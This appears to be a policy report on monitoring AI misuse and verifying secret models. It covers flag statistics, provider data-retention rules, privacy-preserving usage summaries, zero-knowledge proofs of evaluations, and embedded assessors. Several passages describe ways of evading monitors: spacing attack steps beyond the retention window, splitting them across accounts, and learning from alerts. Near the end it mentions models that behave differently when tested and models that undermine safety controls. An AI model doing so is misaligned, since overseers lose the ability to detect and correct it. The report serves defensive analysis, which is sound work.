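The ratio here is 0.99/0.001, or 990. If one account in a million belongs to an attacker who sends only malicious requests, a single flag raises the odds that an account is the attacker's to about 1 to 1,010. Each further independent flag would multiply the odds by 990 again, so a second would make them about even and a third would make them nearly a thousand to one.

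In practice the flags are not independent. Someone who tests computer networks for a living will trigger a hacking filter repeatedly. If half of all wrongly flagged accounts get another flag on their next request, the second flag only doubles the odds, to about 1 to 510. Counting flags is therefore not enough, and the monitor also has to look at how the requests fit together, which requires the conversations or fairly detailed notes about them.

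Published accuracy figures rarely allow this calculation for a real system. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests of a classifier for nuclear-related conversations, which it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Accuracy combines missed threats and false alarms in one number. If the classifier wrongly flagged 4% of harmless nuclear conversations, and one such conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, it would raise about 400 false alerts for each true one. Anthropic says early results on real conversations suggest the classifier works well.

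In 2025, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, an outside filter cannot catch every harmful request if it uses much less computation than the model does.

### The dispute over retention

Until 2026, business customers with strict confidentiality rules could often get zero data retention even for the most capable models. Anthropic ended this for its new top tier, Mythos-class models. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June the company would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. The change affected organisations that had arranged for zero retention, but not users on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept for safety purposes.

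In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called the retention rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. It argued that retention was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It pointed out that some recent models had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content, which many organisations could not accept. OpenAI agreed that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions, including repeated attempts to get around safeguards, coordination between accounts, and agents that carry on after being told to stop. But it proposed having automated systems look for these patterns without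 giving its staff access to the conversations.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it said it had developed with more than 100 customers. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company defended the reasons for its June rule but said customers could now store the records in their own cloud accounts. Many customers had told Anthropic that they accepted the need for review but wanted their own employees to do it. Banks, law firms and drug companies have strict rules about who may see privileged documents, inside information or safety reports, and their own reviewers already have the training and clearance to handle them.

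Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued it needs to store data "for a meaningful period of time" but never explained why that period should be 30 days. The new system analyses a rolling window of traffic, and Anthropic did not give the window's length. The length matters because an attacker can space out the steps of an attack. If the window were 30 days, steps taken 31 days apart would never appear in it together.

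### How the two systems compare

The table shows the two designs as the companies have described them.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | The customer or OpenAI | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses this option |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
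| What the provider's staff learn from an alert | Its category and severity | Anthropic describes alerts to customers only |
| Who investigates | The customer, though OpenAI can take enforcement action | The customer |
| Exceptions | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; human review where the law requires it | None listed in the announcement |

In both systems, software still reads the conversations. The customer's encryption keys protect the stored records from employees and thieves, but the monitoring program needs readable text. Customers rely on a promise that no person at the provider will look. Protected hardware with attestation, which OpenAI is testing separately in its Private Inference service, could give customers stronger evidence of which program reads their data.

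The two systems differ mainly in what happens after an alert. Under OpenAI's system, OpenAI receives a narrow signal about the type of activity and uses it to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert, investigates with its own records, and can show some of them to OpenAI to appeal. Under Anthropic's system, the alert goes directly to the customer, whose staff handle it. Pogorelec reports that each alert produces a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses, which the customer can feed into its existing security software.

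If customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or a Google-managed deployment, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. This keeps the data in fewer hands, but may make it harder to connect events across companies. Suppose an attacker steals accounts at three firms and carries out one step of an attack through each. Each firm's storage then contains one harmless-looking step. OpenAI might notice related signals from three customers at about the same time, though a category and a severity give it little to compare. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained how well its system handles such a case.

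### Where things stood in December

By late November, the two companies' rules had become more alike than they were during the August dispute. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system is in public beta on Anthropic's developer platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow.

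Anthropic still keeps records for 30 days by default. Its *Covered Models* lists six models to which this rule applies, including Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic then deletes the records automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. While the new system rolls out, eligible organisations can use the three Fable models with zero retention, normally only for their own internal applications. These organisations are still subject to Anthropic's usage rules and its checks on individual requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for instance after misuse.

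OpenAI also keeps business customers' data by default. OpenAI's developer documentation gives 30 days as the normal limit for its abuse monitoring logs, and customers need approval for zero retention. Approved customers can combine it with Private Safety Processing if they set up their own storage. But OpenAI reserves the right to make certain models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, after written notice. There are two versions of this:

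- Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. For some services, it may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged ones.
- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

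An appendix to OpenAI's technical white paper on Private Safety Processing describes the first arrangement. In August, OpenAI had said that customers would control the keys to any content it stored for them. In its documentation, OpenAI promises encryption but doesn't repeat the commitment about keys, so a customer who depends on that control should ask for it in the contract.

### When the customer is the attacker

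Sending alerts to customers works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if somebody has stolen an employee's login, or if one of its AI agents has broken into an internal database. The bank can also investigate faster than the provider, because it knows what its employees are supposed to be doing. Stolen credentials are a good reason to keep records, since each request made with them may look ordinary on its own.

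A company that sets out to misuse the model has no reason to act on alerts about itself. It might ignore them, or use them to learn which behaviour the monitor flags. If it controls where the records are stored, it might also try to delete or alter them. The same problem can arise if the employee who handles the alerts is misusing the model.

Both companies partly address this by offering these arrangements only to organisations they have approved and by continuing to check each request separately. OpenAI's signal lets it act without the customer's cooperation, and Safety Retention lets its staff read flagged conversations in severe cases. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in advance, which would give a guilty customer time to stop or move elsewhere. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary zero-retention arrangement, and says its enforcement systems still cover customers who use it. It has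 not described in the same detail what it would do under its new system if a customer ignored a serious alert.

Many business customers also resell access by building products for the public. Even honest ones may know very little about their users. OpenAI makes customers with reduced monitoring responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. A large software firm can set up a team to do this, but a start-up with five employees may struggle.

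Checking alerts could take considerable work. If a bank sent ten million requests a month and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, its staff would have 10,000 false alerts to check each month. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,700 hours, or ten people working full time. A system that looks at patterns should produce far fewer alerts than one that flags single requests, but customers can't plan for the work without knowing how many to expect. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

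### Checking whether the monitoring works

Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible because security companies have long worked with signals derived from data they don't keep. Gogia thinks the hard part is verification. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of attacks its new system catches or what share of its alerts are false. Outsiders can't calculate these figures because only customers have the records.

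Customers could measure part of this themselves. Their reviewers decide which alerts are real, so they can estimate the share that are false. They could also stage attacks to estimate how many the monitor misses. If it caught all of 200 staged attacks, they could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1.5% of similar attacks. The result would be weak evidence about attacks that nobody thought to stage, and one customer's tests would not cover misuse spread across several companies. A provider could let an independent examiner run such tests across many customers and publish the results without revealing any real conversations.

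Misuse detection is easier to check when the provider keeps the conversations, as under Anthropic's June rule. Its staff can read a flagged exchange to decide whether the alert was right, and can run an improved classifier on last month's records to find attacks the old one missed. If customers hold the records, the provider's software could still rerun its checks, but its staff would depend on customers to report false alarms, and customers who consider those confidential may not report them.

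### Consumer accounts

None of this gives ordinary users new privacy. According to Axios, Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and API customers, and the data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans stay the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that zero retention never applied to those plans. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June rule still covers subscribers outside the enterprise programme who use Mythos-class models.

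The companies justify the new systems by pointing to business customers' legal and contractual duties. Safety is another reason to treat consumers differently, although neither company cites it. A bank has a contract, a known address and a security team, but a new consumer account may have only an email address, and the only person who could receive an alert is the one who may have caused it. Still, it is uncomfortable that someone who asks a chatbot about a frightening diagnosis has less privacy protection than a company that uses the same model to summarise its invoices.

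### Summaries of what people do with a model

Providers also want to know how people use their models in general, including kinds of misuse for which no filter exists yet. In December 2024, Anthropic published a system called Clio that summarises large numbers of conversations without showing them to its analysts. It works in four main steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private details.
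2. The system turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and a summary, again without private details. The system drops clusters that come from too few users or conversations.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that might identify someone.

Analysts see only the remaining clusters, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also used a model to rate how much private information remained after each step, and found that hardly any reached the final summaries.

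Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did. Clio also showed that existing filters had wrongly flagged people who wanted feedback on their CVs, because a CV contains personal details, and *Dungeons & Dragons* players who were planning fights. Anthropic has to identify the accounts involved to act on Clio's findings, so a small group of authorised staff can trace the results of safety investigations back to them. Those investigations therefore offer less privacy than the general summaries.

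Clio protects privacy through several safeguards that usually work but offer no mathematical guarantee. A minimum cluster size protects people only if the other conversations in the cluster come from other people. An attacker who knows roughly what a victim discussed could open many accounts and submit similar conversations. The cluster would then meet the minimum size, and its summary might include details that only the victim had supplied. The model that checks for private information may miss these details, particularly if they look like a general description of the group.

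Google researchers addressed this in 2025 with Urania, a version that satisfies differential privacy. It forms the clusters with a differentially private method, then counts the keywords in each cluster and adds noise to the counts. A language model writes each summary from the remaining keywords, without access to the conversations, so the privacy guarantee holds whatever the model writes.

Suppose the counting step takes one keyword from each conversation, so adding or removing a conversation changes one count by 1. For ε = 1, the system can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1 to each count and keep only keywords whose noisy count is above 20. The noise is usually within a few units of zero, so it makes no practical difference if 5,000 conversations contribute "visa application". If only one contributes the name of a rare disease, the noise would have to exceed 19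 for that keyword to be kept, which happens about three times in a billion. If each conversation contributed five keywords, the noise would have to be five times as large for the same guarantee.

The Google team compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. Stronger privacy made the summaries less detailed, but language-model judges sometimes preferred Urania's summaries, in one comparison up to 70% of the time. The team also tested whether an attacker could tell from the summaries if a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance. Because the attack was weak against both, the test gives only modest evidence of a practical difference. Urania's main advantage is that its guarantee also covers stronger attacks, including those in which the attacker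 fills a cluster with fake conversations.

That guarantee also limits Urania's usefulness for catching misuse. Differential privacy hides anything that only one record reveals, including a lone attacker among a million users. A spam network that produces 10,000 conversations will still show up in the summaries if the guarantee covers single conversations. But if it covers everything a user writes, an attacker with one account will stay hidden however many requests they send. A provider can use private summaries to discover a new kind of misuse once it is common and then train a filter to recognise it, but to find the first person to try it, the provider has to monitor individual accounts.

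## Testing and auditing models that must stay secret

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or three times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

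Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

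The public still learned something new from METR's access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twice as fast, and it considered a higher figure plausible. By METR's calculation, one of the leading indicators in that version implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

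Evaluators also need secrecy, because they have to keep test questions out of training data and some questions are too dangerous to publish. If the developer won't share its weights and the evaluator won't share its questions, they need another way to run the test, and the public needs a reason to believe the result.

### Proving a test score

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a secret model really gave certain answers without revealing its weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built the first practical system for proving whole evaluations of many kinds of model. It works like this:

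1. The developer converts the model into a fixed list of arithmetic operations and publishes a fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the developer can't find different weights that match it.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and records the answers.
3. For each answer, the developer computes a proof that weights with this fingerprint produce this answer to this question.
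4. The developer publishes the answers and proofs, and anyone can check them and calculate the score.
5. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that it came from the same weights.

A developer may want to hide the model's answers, because a competitor could use them to train a copy. It can then publish another proof that it calculated the score correctly, but outsiders can't look for problems that an average conceals. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces. Their proof system also reveals the general type of model, though not its weights.

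Checking a proof takes much less work than doing the original calculation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains the main idea. The prover encodes all the intermediate numbers as polynomials and commits to them, so it can't change them afterwards. If the calculation is correct, certain polynomials must be identical, and the verifier tests this at a random point.

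Two different polynomials agree at only a few points. For example, x² + 1 and 3x − 1 are equal only when x is 1 or 2. If the verifier picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random, a prover who used the wrong polynomial escapes detection about 2% of the time (2/101). Real systems choose from so many numbers that cheating has practically no chance of success. The random point normally comes from a hash of the commitment, so the prover can't choose it and anyone can check the proof later. For steps that aren't additions or multiplications, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a table of correct values.

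### From 46 minutes per token to a hundred tokens a second

The proofs by South and colleagues were small and quick to check but very slow to produce. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, the proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking it took under three seconds.

Later systems could handle much larger models. The survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes on a model with 13 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core, but doesn't describe the experiment. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced its own system, with early test results on one Nvidia H100 GPU and a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

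The best published figures come from FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

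| System | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | about 15 minutes per proof |
| Preprint (2025) | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| Earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 51 seconds per token |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 0.009 seconds per token |

The hardware differs between rows, so the table shows only the rough scale of the improvement. Pogorelec (2026) gives more detailed figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. It then proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving an answer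 takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

These computing times are manageable for many evaluations. If a test has 1,000 questions, and each question and its answer total 1,024 tokens, one GPU could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours. Checking the proofs one after another would take 4.7 hours. Tests of AI agents involve far more text. If each of 1,000 tasks used 100,000 tokens, one GPU would need ten and a half days to produce the proofs, even if FlashProve could handle such long texts at the same speed.

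FlashProve's developers used Claude to help build it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, they wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees. They don't guarantee that the paper, the machine-checked version and the running code match exactly. They also haven't formally verified the prover, the software that generates a proof for each of the model's answers. A bug in the prover shouldn't make the verifier accept a false answer, because the verifier checks every proof independently. But it could leak information about the weights, so a developer with a valuable secret model would want to examine the prover closely.

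### Checking a few answers at random

Few providers would accept 72 times as much computation for every answer. South and colleagues point out that a provider can answer immediately, keep a record and produce a proof later, only if somebody asks for one.

If a share p of the answers is false and an auditor picks n answers at random, the probability of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

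If 5% of the answers are false, 90 checks have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) of catching at least one. This chance hardly depends on the total number of answers, so 90 proofs are enough for a thousand answers or a million. For the same 99% chance, an auditor needs 459 checks if 1% of the answers are false and 4,603 if 0.1% are.

Proving 90 answers from the 1,000-question test above would take 14 minutes of GPU time, compared with 2.6 hours for all 1,000. If the developer had faked more than 5% of the answers, at least one check would almost certainly fail, so an auditor who finds no false answers can be fairly confident that faking has not raised the score by more than five percentage points. Proving one in every thousand everyday answers would add about 7% to a provider's GPU costs.

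The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check, and the auditor must treat a refusal to provide a proof as a failure. Spot checks are weak against rare, targeted cheating. If a provider used a different model for ten answers in a million, 90 random checks would catch it less than 0.1% of the time. A customer who suspects a particular answer can do better by challenging it directly.

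Honest providers can also fail a check. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the provider has to record the random numbers it used. GPUs also round numbers differently from the arithmetic in the proof, and a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses. South and colleagues therefore allow a margin of error. If the margin is too wide, a provider might pass the check with a slightly different model.

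Some faster methods offer weaker guarantees than zero-knowledge proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts protocols for private inference to check which model a provider ran. On one pass through Llama 2 7B, its method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system of the time, though that comparison predates FlashProve. In another approach, the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in its calculation and reveals only a few that the auditor picks at random. This can take milliseconds, but a cheating provider is more likely to escape any one check.

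### Keeping the questions secret as well

South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a private benchmark as a "gold standard", but their system doesn't by itself hide the questions from the developer. The developer has to run the model on them to produce a zero-knowledge proof.

If the only worry is that the developer might train on the questions, the evaluator can wait to reveal them until the developer has published a fingerprint of its model's weights. The evaluator can publish a fingerprint of the questions beforehand to show that it didn't choose them to suit a particular model. This works once for each set of questions, because the developer could train its next model on them. It doesn't help if the questions themselves are dangerous.

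A trusted execution environment can keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program and check the machine's attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The program runs the test inside the protected area and releases the score, with a signed statement that identifies the program, the model and the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has run pilots of similar tests with government evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute.

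Protected hardware takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the public has to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. A developer that hosts the machine has a motive to forge a good score and the opportunity to attack the hardware, so a neutral data centre would be safer. Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption could protect both secrets without a trusted chip, but they are much too slow for most tests of frontier models.

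Both sides also have to examine the test program, because a dishonest evaluator could write one that leaks the weights, and a dishonest developer could try to have the questions copied into the results. Releasing only the score makes either leak almost impossible. A whole-number score from 0 to 1,000 can carry at most ten bits of information, while the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up trillions of bits.

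The evaluator also learns very little from a single number. If a model fails a task, the evaluator may want to read its answer to find out whether it lacked the ability, misunderstood the instructions or refused. But if the protected machine releases the full answers, it reveals much more about the model and possibly the questions. The two sides have to agree before the test on how much to release, when the evaluator doesn't yet know what will be important.

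### Proofs about training

Some AI rules would apply to how developers train models, such as which data or how much computing power they use. A proof of training has to cover every training step and is much harder to produce than a proof of one answer.

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, which can prove that a model came from ordinary training on a dataset whose fingerprint the developer has published. The developer can then prove facts about the hidden data, such as whether it includes copyrighted material. ZKAudit works on an image classifier and on recommendation systems, both of which need far less computation than a modern language model.

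In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 examples. VaultGemma has a hundred times as many parameters and was trained for 100,000 steps with much larger batches. Even at 15 minutes each, proving that many steps one after another would take almost three years. Nobody appears to have published a complete proof of training for a large language model.

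Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI therefore rely mostly on sampling. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that developers save copies of the weights throughout training and record the training steps between them. Inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check the record. If a run had 10,000 parts, repeating 90 of them would take 0.9% of the original computation and, by the calculation above, would almost certainly expose a developer that had falsified 5% of the parts. A developer that had falsified only one part would have a 99.1% chance of escaping detection. The inspectors would also see some of the weights and data, unless the checks ran inside protected hardware.

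A perfect record of one training run doesn't rule out another, secret one, so inspectors also have to check how the chips were used. Suppose a data centre can perform 10²⁵ operations in a month, and the developer declares that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that month. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer then has to account for the remaining 4 × 10²⁴.

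According to Anthropic, proofs of inference could become one of the tools for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. A provider might say that its chips were answering customers' questions, and Constantin reports that regulators could use the proofs to check that the chips were running approved models. Proving every answer would take far more computing power than producing the answers, so here too inspectors would have to pick answers at random. They would also need a reliable count of the chips, because a proof from one data centre doesn't cover another that they don't know exists.

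### Assessors on site

The alternative is to let outsiders in and restrict what they can publish. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task, includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible researchers (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

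With this access, assessors can investigate questions that are hard to turn into a fixed test. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls.

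The arrangements are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that employees can tell assessors what the assessments are missing. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

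Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. It covers the computing costs but pays no fee.

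Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Its full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public if restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo can similarly explain the limits on its work. It can publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently, but it can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

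The table compares on-site assessment with the two technical methods.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Test in protected hardware | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the public has to trust | Whoever checked the proof system and its software | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | The assessors, and the developer's choice of what to show them |
| Can the test questions stay hidden from the developer? | No | Yes | Depends on the agreement |
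| Can the examiner follow up on surprises? | Only with another test | Only with another test | Yes, within the agreed access |
| Main cost | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference | At most about 27% of throughput | Weeks or months of expert work |

Cryptographic proofs could make some of the assessors' findings easier to believe. METR's estimate for Anthropic rests partly on benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic could in principle commit to each model and prove this speedup without revealing the models or their individual scores. A company that wants to hide an internal model's capabilities from competitors could prove only that the model's score is below an agreed danger level. Neither company appears to have done this.

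Other findings can't be proved because they depend on judgement. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, after weighing interviews and data that had several plausible interpretations. METR could prove that it had calculated a figure correctly from the data, but not that its judgement was sound.

### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is only as useful as the underlying test. If a test of biological knowledge contains only easy questions, a proven score is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. A developer could also word the questions in a way that makes the model appear less capable than it is.

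The developer could also repeat a test and publish only the best result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the proof of that passing attempt would be valid. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the questions, instructions and source of random numbers in advance and requiring a proof of every attempt.

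The tested model may also differ from the one that people use. A proof with the same fingerprint can show that a particular answer came from the tested weights, but it covers only that answer. Developers add instructions, filters and tools to a model before release, and these can change its behaviour while the weights stay the same. If a customer fine-tunes the model, the fingerprint changes and the old test result no longer applies. If a company uses a model only internally, outside customers receive no answers that they could challenge.

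The same software can behave differently when it detects a test. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to detect laboratory emissions tests and change their performance. A zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed that the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, but they would still have polluted more on the road.

An AI model can behave differently in tests than in use, even if nobody intends it. Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. A backdoor like those described earlier also stays hidden if no test question contains its trigger. Cryptographers have proved that a developer can plant certain flaws that no practical amount of testing will find.

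Evaluators can make tests look more like real use, or study records of real use. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine controls during everyday work at the company, and whether the models' reasoning would have revealed the attempts.
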